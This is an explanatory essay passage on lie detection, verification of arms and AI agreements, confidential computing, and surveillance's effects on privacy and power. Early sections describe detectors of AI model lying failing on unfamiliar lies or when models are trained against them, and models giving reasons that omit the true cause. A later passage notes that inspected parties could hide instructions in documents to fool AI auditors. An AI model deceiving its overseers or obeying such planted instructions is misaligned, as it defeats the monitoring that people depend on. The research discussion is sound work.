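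Other detectors have had trouble with unfamiliar lies. On the 0.5-to-1 index used for the polygraph, detectors trained by Hopkins and colleagues scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Simply asking a large model whether a transcript contained a lie sometimes worked better, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 this way. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that a detector trained on one type of data could raise an impractical number of false alarms on another. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Avoiding AI Deception* that detection can also fail when developers train a model against the detector.

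Even the idea of a lie is less clear for a model than for a person. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight probes it tested could not reliably pick out the falsehoods. An actor who says "I killed the king" on stage isn't lying, and it is hard to say whether a model playing a part is more like the actor or a liar. Something like self-deception also occurs. In one experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, models chose wrong answers because a star marked them, then gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the star. The models may have had no access to the real cause. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that almost everyone at a 2026 meeting of researchers agreed that a serious study must explain how it determines whether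 a model is really lying.

Testing an AI could also help rival governments trust each other more. In 2023 Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this would happen if researchers could show that an advanced model was planning to take over the world. The governments still could not read each other's minds, but neither would have to prove its own good intentions, because each could see that the other had the same strong reason to slow down. This works only while the danger looks large. Shulman warned that once safety work had cut the risk to 1 per cent or less, people might round it down to zero and start racing again.

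### What honesty cannot promise

A perfect lie detector that both sides trusted could resolve many private information problems. It could show whether a threat was a bluff, whether an official knew of a hidden programme, and whether a leader had already decided to attack. It would not show who would win a war. If two leaders were each sure of victory, both would pass the test and learn that the other was not bluffing, but at least one would still be wrong. The device also would not help a government like Japan's in 1904, which could not safely reveal why it was confident.

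Fearon's other problem, commitment, would remain because the device reads only present beliefs, and a promise is about future actions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. One difficulty is that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it was strong enough to drop the pretense. A perfect lie detector would expose that plan.

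A reliable lie detector would do much less about two other difficulties. A "type shift" occurs when leaders change their aims or lose office to people with different ones. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a shift to hostile aims, a promise that is sincere today is more likely than not to have lapsed after seven years. A "power shift" changes what a government can gain by breaking its word. A president may sincerely believe that he would never abuse overwhelming power, but he could be wrong, because he has never had it.

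Repeating the test every year would help if the rival had time to respond to a failed test. But if the country being tested was about to gain a decisive advantage, a failed test could persuade its rival to attack before it was too late.

Even so, a passed test might sometimes be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50, 60 and 80 per cent, for an overall danger of 24 per cent, and would attack if the danger were above 20 per cent. If a lie test lowered the chance of use to 50 per cent, the danger would fall to 15 per cent and the rival would hold back. But if the rival were certain that the United States would get such an advantage, the same test would lower the danger only from 80 to 50 per cent, and the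 rival would still attack.

The rival could also ask the president whether he is certain that everyone who holds his office over the next twenty years will keep his promise. An honest answer would have to be no.

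## Verifying an agreement without exposing secrets

Verification relies on evidence of what a country has done, so it can work even between governments that expect each other to lie. Even a sincere president can't guarantee what his successors will do, but a rival doesn't need that guarantee if its inspectors can return every month for the next twenty years. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that with enough monitoring it doesn't matter whether either side has aggressive aims, because each would see the other arming and could respond.

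### When cheating does not pay

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. They only have to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that a government gains *g* if it breaks an agreement undetected, loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and gains or loses nothing if it complies. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL* on average. This is negative when

*d* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

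With *g* = 1 and *L* = 3, the government would do better to comply as long as the chance of detection was above 25 per cent, so inspectors could miss almost three violations out of four.

The more a country could gain by cheating in secret, the better the monitoring must be. If secret cheating would gain 9 instead of 1, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 per cent. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power much less under the limit.

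False alarms also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating, because they harm governments that comply. If an innocent government has a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused, and also loses 3 if it is, it loses 0.3 on average by complying. The average payoff from cheating must then be below −0.3, which requires a detection rate above 32.5 per cent.

Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a secret weapons programme takes twelve months and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each month. They have a 72 per cent chance of noticing it before it is finished. But if the other side needs six months to respond, inspectors must notice it in the first six months, and the chance of that is 47 per cent. If the other side needs ten months, the chance is 19 per cent, so cheating would probably succeed.

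An agreement can still be worth making even if a state would respond slowly to cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that without an agreement, the cheater would arm just as fast and its rival would respond just as slowly. If monitoring detects cheating perfectly and reveals nothing else, an agreement leaves neither side worse off and saves both money while it lasts, but monitoring usually reveals other information too.

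### What else an inspector sees

An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how thick its walls are and where the guards stand. The inspection needed to prove compliance thus reveals secrets that weaken the inspected country, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose inspectors would have to visit ten bases a year to deter cheating, but after six visits they would know enough to help their own air force destroy the country's defences. No number of visits would satisfy both governments, even if both sincerely wanted a deal.

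They think this is what went wrong in Iraq. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Inspectors also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

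Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing, and the pattern of obstruction supports their own explanation. Their claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off is less convincing, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone anyway.

The trade-off also helps explain which weapons governments limited between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one "from one source or another". The naval powers could therefore limit large warships without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to count, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and an airliner factory could start making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. Had the French seen the "bareness of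 the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend France.

Better monitoring from outside can avoid the problem. Talks on freezing the superpowers' nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the SALT I negotiations succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile silos from space. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

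### Missiles, chemicals and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles that satellites could not reliably find, because they were small and moved on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

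The negotiators then looked for the least intrusive inspection that would still work. The United States suggested closely monitoring a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets. Both sides knew that inspectors might miss some cheating, but they thought the risk was small enough to sign the agreement.

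The inspections ended in 2001, on the treaty's schedule. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Inspections can show that a country is complying, but they cannot force it to keep admitting inspectors.

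The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strongest inspection rights of any treaty. Inspectors can interview staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member may not refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no country has ever demanded one. Inspectors have confirmed that members destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, but they also concluded that Syria, which joined in 2013, later attacked its own people with chemical weapons. Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. In the formula, *d* was high but *L* was too low.

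The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to visit the laboratory. Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

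Inspections would have helped, but in biology they are unusually hard to carry out without exposing secrets. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same equipment, so inspectors would have to look closely at commercial processes that companies want to protect. Even intrusive inspections may fail, as they largely did with Iraq's biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country.

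### Getting an answer without seeing the data

The sensor at the missile factory gave inspectors the answer to one question and very little else. Confidential verification extends this idea to computers. It has four steps:

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether any model trained in a data centre used more than a set amount of computing power.
2. The inspected side supplies the relevant data.
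3. A process that both sides have examined computes the answer.
4. Only the answer leaves, and the process erases the data.

The inspected side could cheat in the second step by supplying false records. Cryptographic commitments make this harder. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string or, in practice, produce a different file with the same string. If the data centre's equipment sends the other side a commitment whenever it records some work, the other side can detect any later edits because the edited records won't match the commitments.

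For the third step, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together. The inspected country would bring its records there, and the computers would compare them with the commitments and run the agreed tests. The inspecting country may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train the model to pass (Harack, *AI Verification*, 2026).

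Even limited answers can reveal a lot if the inspecting side can keep asking questions. Suppose a country has between 1 and 1,024 warheads. A rival that asks whether it has more than 512, and then keeps halving the range, will learn the exact number after ten yes-or-no questions. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording.

Verifying nuclear warheads requires a physical version of the same method. Inspectors want to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, not a dummy, but the owner cannot let them see its shape or materials. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed firing neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors. The counts would normally form a picture of the design, so the owner secretly sets each detector to start above zero. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point,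 the detector there starts at 700. With a real warhead, every detector then ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. A dummy would leave some counts too high or too low.

The owner could try to choose head starts that would let a dummy pass. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object and which on a warhead they already accept as genuine. An owner who has rigged one set has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping it in all of ten rounds. The method's weak point is that it relies on the second warhead being genuine, so inspectors might have to choose that warhead at random from missiles already in service.

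These are all examples of structured transparency, which means designing a system so that each party learns what it needs and nothing more. Trask and colleagues set out the general approach in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), and argue that such tools can reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and putting data to good use, but are not complete solutions on their own. Even a perfectly private calculation can mislead if the question is badly chosen or the files are incomplete.

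An AI auditor might cope better with missing files. Some researchers imagine two organizations hiring an AI auditor to check agreed facts about one of them. Like an AI go-between for governments, it would read secret records that the operator later deleted, but it would also ask for anything that seemed missing and send both sides the same report. A simple program can count chip-hours, but an AI auditor could also notice that a laboratory had hired forty engineers for a project missing from its accounts.

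The researchers who suggest such auditors admit that the most useful versions would need to be extremely reliable. Both sides would also need evidence that the computer was running the agreed auditor and not keeping a copy of the files. The inspected organization might hide instructions to the AI in its documents, and if every auditor used the same underlying model, one trick could fool them all. Even auditors that made no errors could be dangerous, because people planning a coup or fixing prices could use confidential auditors to make sure that their partners kept their promises.

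Simpler versions already work. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today. It relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden even while the chip is processing it. But he warns that the feature's designers did not design it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, which a treaty between them would require.

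### What inspectors could check about AI

A government that wants to verify an AI agreement has to check that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways of gathering evidence, from features built into chips to interviews with staff. The estimates in this table come from that paper, Harack and colleagues, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

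| Source of evidence | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | What each chip has done | Both sides must trust whoever made the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely |
| Devices attached to the network | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Nobody has tested a full system against a hostile state | Perhaps several months for simple devices, longer for secure ones |
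| Power sensors | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error | Early experiments |
| Visits by inspectors | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Inspectors see only the sites they can enter | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Staff may be loyal, frightened or good at lying | Needs little preparation |
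| Spies and satellites | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites look ordinary | In use now |

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because armies will not want foreigners examining their drones. Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. Estimates of how long network devices would take to develop differ partly because they describe different tasks. Engineers might build a simple device in months, but one that a hostile government cannot fool could take years.

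Counting chips and installing cameras would be a good start, but it wouldn't show whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could try to tell the difference by measuring the electricity the chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of a single AI chip during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

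At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, since training a large model would set off alarms on many chips at once. A more serious problem is that the method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator tampers with the recording, the software can miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. Kimpson also did not test the software against an operator who kept changing tactics to avoid detection.

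Scher and Thiergart favour physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers but not to train a large model with other groups. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see the code. A similar idea is to monitor the whole data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would do this and provide raw evidence for later checks, although it would not itself determine whether the work was legal.

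### Hidden data centres and small teams

A government that does not want inspectors in its data centre can build another one elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, powerful AI chips introduced in 2022. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

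The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried to hide it. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Ordinary companies probably own many of the rest, but about a million could remain unaccounted for.

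Tracking new chips is more promising than searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would still have to find chips sold before the agreement.

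Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is one condition under which verification has worked in the past. Its size and purpose may set it apart, but its hardware would not. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and AI chips are an extreme case because an operator can switch them between the two by changing the software.

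Adding more checks helps only if they cover the route a cheater would take. Suppose three independent checks each have a 40 per cent chance of catching forbidden training in a declared data centre, which gives them a 78 per cent chance together. If searches for hidden sites have only a 20 per cent chance of success, a cheating government will build a hidden site instead. The chance of catching it is then below the 25 per cent needed in the earlier example, however good the checks on declared sites are.

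Whistleblowers might expose either kind of cheating. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is more than 99 per cent if 500 people know, but only 18 per cent if 20 do. Governments could raise these chances by offering whistleblowers rewards and their families asylum. Scher models the rewards on an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

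AI could make whistleblowing less effective. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and copies of a model won't defect and expose it. Inspectors might instead read the systems' logs or question the models, but the project's managers would control both.

Research is harder to verify than large training runs. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known technique could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. An agreement to limit research would therefore rely mainly on people. Inspectors could work full-time inside known laboratories, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI could also review the laboratories' code and report only violations.

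Scher also suggests testing researchers and officials with lie detection, as a weak signal that might prompt further investigation. A failed polygraph could help inspectors decide which laboratory to visit next, but the agreement would not depend on the result.

### Whether the equipment is honest

Confidential verification reduces the need to trust people, but everyone has to trust some equipment. A chip might contain a hidden circuit that copies secrets or reports whatever its maker wants. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They therefore prefer separate devices that are made with older, simpler technology and that both countries could produce together.

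The two sides could also take apart a random sample of the devices. If 50 of 1,000 devices had a hidden circuit, inspectors who took apart 60 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one device were bad, their chance would be 6 per cent, so the system should not rely on any single device to keep an important secret. Ansari argues that the equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That fits the deterrence condition, since a government that expects to be caught tampering has a reason not to try. Such evidence is less reassuring when the equipment guards secrets, because discovering a leak does not make the information secret again.

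Software is easier to check than a finished chip. Engineers can write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer can check every step. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls the rest), but the work took about 20 person-years. AI models that can write proofs may greatly reduce the labor required.

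Such proofs could be very useful for a treaty, because two hostile governments could check the same proof on their own computers. But a proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not show that the chip works as claimed, or that a data centre is running that program. Engineers would have to prove the properties that matter for a treaty, such as that the program releases only the agreed answer.

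The cryptography needs checking too, because methods that experts trust can fail. MD5 and SHA-1 were once standard ways to calculate the kind of fingerprint used in commitments. In 2004 Chinese researchers produced two different inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint, and in 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute did the same for SHA-1. Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, and in August 2024 NIST published its first standards designed to resist them.

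Governments would expect a treaty to last for decades, so its designers should assume that some of its cryptography will be broken in that time. If somebody learned to produce two files with the same commitment, a country could replace an incriminating record with an innocent one. Inspectors could guard against this by making a second commitment with an unrelated method and by replacing old methods before they fail.

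Broken encryption would be harder to fix. A spy could copy encrypted records today and read them in ten years if someone has found a way to break the encryption by then. Replacing the encryption method would protect new records but not the stolen copies. The two sides should therefore keep as little data as the checks allow and delete it as soon as they can, although they would then have less evidence to examine if they later suspected cheating.

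## What privacy protects and who gains power

Two governments negotiating a treaty can each insist that the other's inspectors learn only what they need, but a citizen has no such bargaining power over her own government. If officials monitor her phone calls, she may lose something even if nobody misuses the records, because a stranger knows that she is seeing a cancer specialist. The government also gains power, even if she doesn't mind being watched. If she is a journalist, for example, it can find out who her sources are.

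The harm surveillance does to the person watched doesn't always match the power it gives the watcher. A nosy neighbour can make someone miserable without gaining much power, while a secret police force can gain a lot of power from a file whose subject never learns that it exists.

### Neighbours and institutions

On one simple definition, people lose privacy when others learn things about them that they would rather keep to themselves. The more unhappy they are about it, or would be if they understood the consequences, the bigger the loss. People who are optimistic about privacy divide it into social privacy (from family, neighbours and colleagues) and institutional privacy (from governments and companies).

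The case for optimism begins with history. Before industrialization, whole families often slept in one room, and most people could not read and rarely met a stranger. A girl with a question about pregnancy or a doubt about religion had to ask somebody who probably knew her parents. Gossip was dangerous because people who lived close to starvation depended on their neighbours' goodwill. Wealth, cars and the internet have since given most people far more social privacy. A king of France in 1400 would have struggled even to count his subjects, but institutional privacy has declined since then.

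To compare the two trends, the optimists suggest imagining that both returned to pre-industrial levels. Governments and companies would delete everything they know about you, but your extended family would get a live video feed of your bedroom. Most people would probably refuse. The optimists conclude that the past two centuries have been a gain for most people, though not for people like the Uyghurs in China, whose government has used its data to persecute them.

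They also think technology could restore some institutional privacy. Institutions often learn too much because they can't get the information they need without seeing other things too. A guard checking a bag for a bomb has to open it and see everything else inside, whereas a sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. AI could similarly screen messages or video so that no human looks at the innocent ones.

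Cryptography could let institutions calculate an answer from data that none of them can read. Suppose that 1,000 people each hold a secret number, and two agencies want the total. A person whose number is 40 splits it at random into two parts, such as 913 and −873, and sends one to each agency. Each agency adds up the parts it receives, and the two results add up to the total. Neither agency learns anyone's number unless the two collude. Researchers in Estonia used a more elaborate version, called secure multiparty computation, to find out whether students who had jobs were less likely to graduate. They combined education and tax records without seeing either set. Such methods have so far been too slow and awkward for most purposes.

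These tools could greatly reduce the privacy people lose to surveillance, but they do less to limit the power rulers gain from it. The police could use secure computation to find the phones that were near three bank robberies without learning where anyone else had been. They could use the same calculation to find the phones that were near three demonstrations, just as a handler can train a dog to sniff out something other than bombs.

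### Privacy as a condition of self-government

The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *What Privacy Is For* (2013) that people form their characters and opinions gradually, under pressure from everyone around them. Privacy gives them "breathing room" to try out ideas and develop some independence from their surroundings. A society that systematically takes this room away will therefore have fewer citizens capable of governing themselves. Cohen rejects the idea that privacy mainly protects individuals from unwelcome attention, because that idea assumes their characters and opinions are already formed.

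Cohen's main worry is a mild form of surveillance that most people enjoy. Companies watch what each person does and continually tailor the advertisements, search results and news that person sees, and governments use the same data. She calls this modulation. She thinks democratic citizens need enough discomfort to want to improve things, and that modulation removes it.

Cohen and the optimists disagree most about how to measure a loss of privacy. The optimists ask how unhappy people would be if they were properly informed. But if surveillance shapes what people want, those who have lost the most may be content. This is a weakness in the bedroom test, which relies on the preferences of people who grew up with institutional surveillance. It also makes Cohen's claim hard to test, because she could take either complaints or contentment as evidence of harm.

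Cohen argues that surveillance does harm, but she does not claim to show that the harm always outweighs the benefit. Governments need some knowledge of people to govern, and she explicitly leaves open whether national security might justify more. A government could reply that a pandemic that killed billions would leave even less room for self-development than surveillance does.

### What the Stasi left behind

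The best evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or roughly one person in 120. These informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours.

The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already poor or distrustful, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places could mislead. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Berlin made nearly all policy centrally, but each Stasi district office decided how heavily to spy. The economists used only the part of the difference in spying that they could predict from how heavily the Stasi watched the rest of each county's district. In records from the 1920s and 1930s,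 the counties that the Stasi later watched more heavily had not differed systematically from their neighbours in turnout, unemployment or several other respects.

They then looked at how people who had lived in these counties fared after reunification. On average, 0.38 per cent of a county's residents were informers of the most active kind, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. One standard deviation more spying had these effects:

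| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Share of people intending to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The effect on trust is small for any one person: it would move someone from the middle of the range down to about the 46th percentile. But it lasted well over a decade after the Stasi had gone, and the loss of income was about what economists would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. The version published in 2021 reports the same lasting damage to trust.

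Everyone in East Germany lived under the Stasi, so the comparison is between more spying and less, and it can't show the total effect of surveillance. It also can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of what the Stasi did with the information, which included blocking careers and spreading damaging stories. Most importantly, the Stasi watched people through their friends. Surveillance by machines wouldn't require friends to betray each other, so it might do less damage to trust between citizens, though it may not do less damage to their trust in the state.

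### Reading and searching after 2013

People may also avoid lawful activities because they think somebody is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in June 2013 gave researchers a natural test of this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after the disclosures, depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell by a few per cent for terms that raters thought might embarrass people or get them into trouble with the government.

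Neither study followed individuals, so neither can show who stopped reading or why. Changes in the news could also have reduced interest in terrorism, although both studies compared sensitive topics with less sensitive ones. Some people may have switched to tools that hid their identity. The studies also measured the effect of learning about surveillance rather than of the surveillance itself, which had gone on secretly for years. Secret surveillance may therefore do little to discourage reading until somebody reveals it, but it escapes public control in the meantime. A system like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could not be secret, because everybody would wear a monitoring device.

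### When an accusation costs five pence

Lie detection can also change how people treat each other. Most people hesitate to call someone a liar, partly because a false accusation hurts the accuser as well as the accused. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when software can make the accusation first.

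Researchers paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a program that correctly classified 67 per cent of the statements as true or false. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. A correct judgment earned them 50 pence, and a writer they accused of lying lost the chance of a guaranteed £2 bonus. One group had no software, another saw the program's prediction automatically, and a third could buy the prediction for 5 pence. A fourth group could ask for the prediction, but the researchers withheld it.

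Without the lie-detection program, people accused 19 per cent of the writers. When people could buy the program's verdict, 31 per cent did, and 85 per cent of the buyers who got the verdict "lie" made an accusation. Among people who were given the same verdict without asking for it, only 40 per cent made an accusation.

Receiving a verdict roughly doubled accusations among people who asked for one. Those who received it accused 58 per cent of writers, compared with 28 per cent in the fourth group, who asked but received none. People who asked might have been more suspicious than the others, but both of these groups had asked, so that would not explain the difference.

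The published rates also make it possible to work out how many accusations were right. Each group judged 255 true statements and 255 lies:

| Group | Lies correctly called lies | True statements wrongly called lies |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 83 | 79 |

When everybody saw the verdict, people caught more than twice as many lies, and false accusations barely rose. The headline about rising accusations makes this result look much worse than it was. When people had to pay to see the verdict, they caught 43 more lies but also accused 21 more honest writers.

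Lies are rarer in most of life than in this experiment. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, offering the program's verdict for sale would expose about 17 more lies than having no software, but it would also produce about 74 more false accusations. In the experiment, the program labelled 47 per cent of the true statements as lies. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a later paper on similar software, the judges did not know how accurate the program was.

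These results don't contradict Loconte and colleagues' finding that people were reluctant to accept confident accusations, because everyone in that experiment saw the verdicts whether they wanted to or not. Lie detectors may have little effect on people who come across them by chance but a large effect on an employer or official who goes looking for a liar.

Neither experiment can show what would happen in a workplace or police station, because the judges never met the writers, who could not defend themselves or retaliate. Von Schenk and colleagues also point out that the effects on society might build up slowly, and that some could be good if fear of exposure made people more honest.

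### Are thoughts more private than acts?

Many people feel that thoughts should have stronger protection than anything outside the head. Pain and error can confuse the question, so suppose a lie test is painless and never wrong. A vial of a deadly pathogen has disappeared, and 50 people could have taken it. The police require each of them to take the test and answer one question, "Do you know where the vial is?"

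The alternative might be to search 50 homes and read 50 people's messages. The police would learn about illnesses, debts and love affairs that had nothing to do with the vial. With the lie test, they would learn one fact about each person. Most innocent people would probably prefer the test, so it's hard to argue that examining a mind always invades privacy more than searching a house. Courts already require witnesses to say what they know, although many legal systems let people refuse to incriminate themselves.

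Now suppose the police ask "Do you hate the government?" The answer would not help them find the vial, and there are good reasons to protect it. People often have thoughts they didn't choose, and they need to be free to consider an idea before rejecting it. Cohen's breathing room matters most here, because the police would be judging opinions that may still be changing.

The question "Do you intend to release a pathogen?" is a harder case. If one release could kill billions, waiting until someone acts might be too late. Criminal law punishes some plans before they cause harm, but it normally requires an agreement with someone else or a step towards the crime. Until then, a person can change their mind without anyone knowing. The case for asking about intentions is strongest for the staff of a few dangerous laboratories and weakest for a whole population, since most people could not carry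 out such a plan.

Forcing someone to take a test is a problem even if the test is painless. A burglar who takes nothing and wakes nobody has still done something wrong, because it was not up to him whether to come in. A lie test needs a statement to judge, so people can stay silent, though the police could punish them for doing so. Silence would not defeat a perfect version of the concealed information test, which would detect recognition even in somebody who refused to speak.

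Thoughts seem to deserve stronger protection than acts, but how much protection they get should depend mainly on what a person is being asked. Knowledge of a particular crime has the weakest claim to secrecy. Opinions have the strongest, and they are also what an insecure ruler would most like to know.

### How a regime might become permanent

Surveillance that can find people plotting mass murder can also find people plotting to remove a tyrant. Both groups meet in secret, hide their messages and try to obtain weapons. If Germany had had such surveillance in 1944, the officers who tried to kill Hitler would probably never have got a bomb into his headquarters. The families who were hiding Jews would soon have been caught too.

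In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how such regimes end. Popular revolts have seldom brought down a totalitarian government that was fully in control. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and successors with different ideas took over. Caplan therefore saw succession as one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian rule. Another was the existence of freer and richer countries, with which citizens and leaders could compare their own.

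Lie detection could help a ruler with succession. He could ask everyone due for promotion whether they secretly wanted reform, and promote only those who didn't. He could also use it against a coup, which requires several people to trust one another. Suppose 10 of an army's 200 senior officers plot for six months, and the ruler gives a perfect lie test to 20 randomly chosen officers each month. The chance that he never tests a plotter is about 1 in 650.

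Even a poor test could help a ruler remove plotters. With the error rates from the National Research Council's spy example (80 per cent sensitivity and 16 per cent false positives), a ruler who tested 200 officers, 10 of them plotters, would catch 8 of the plotters and wrongly accuse 30 loyal men. No fair court could convict anyone on that evidence, but a dictator could retire all 38. The false alarms that make lie detectors nearly useless for protecting a free country are less of an obstacle to someone who doesn't care about justice. They still harm him, though. Stalin's purges badly weakened the Red Army before the German invasion, and a loyal officer who expects a false accusation has a new reason to join a plot.

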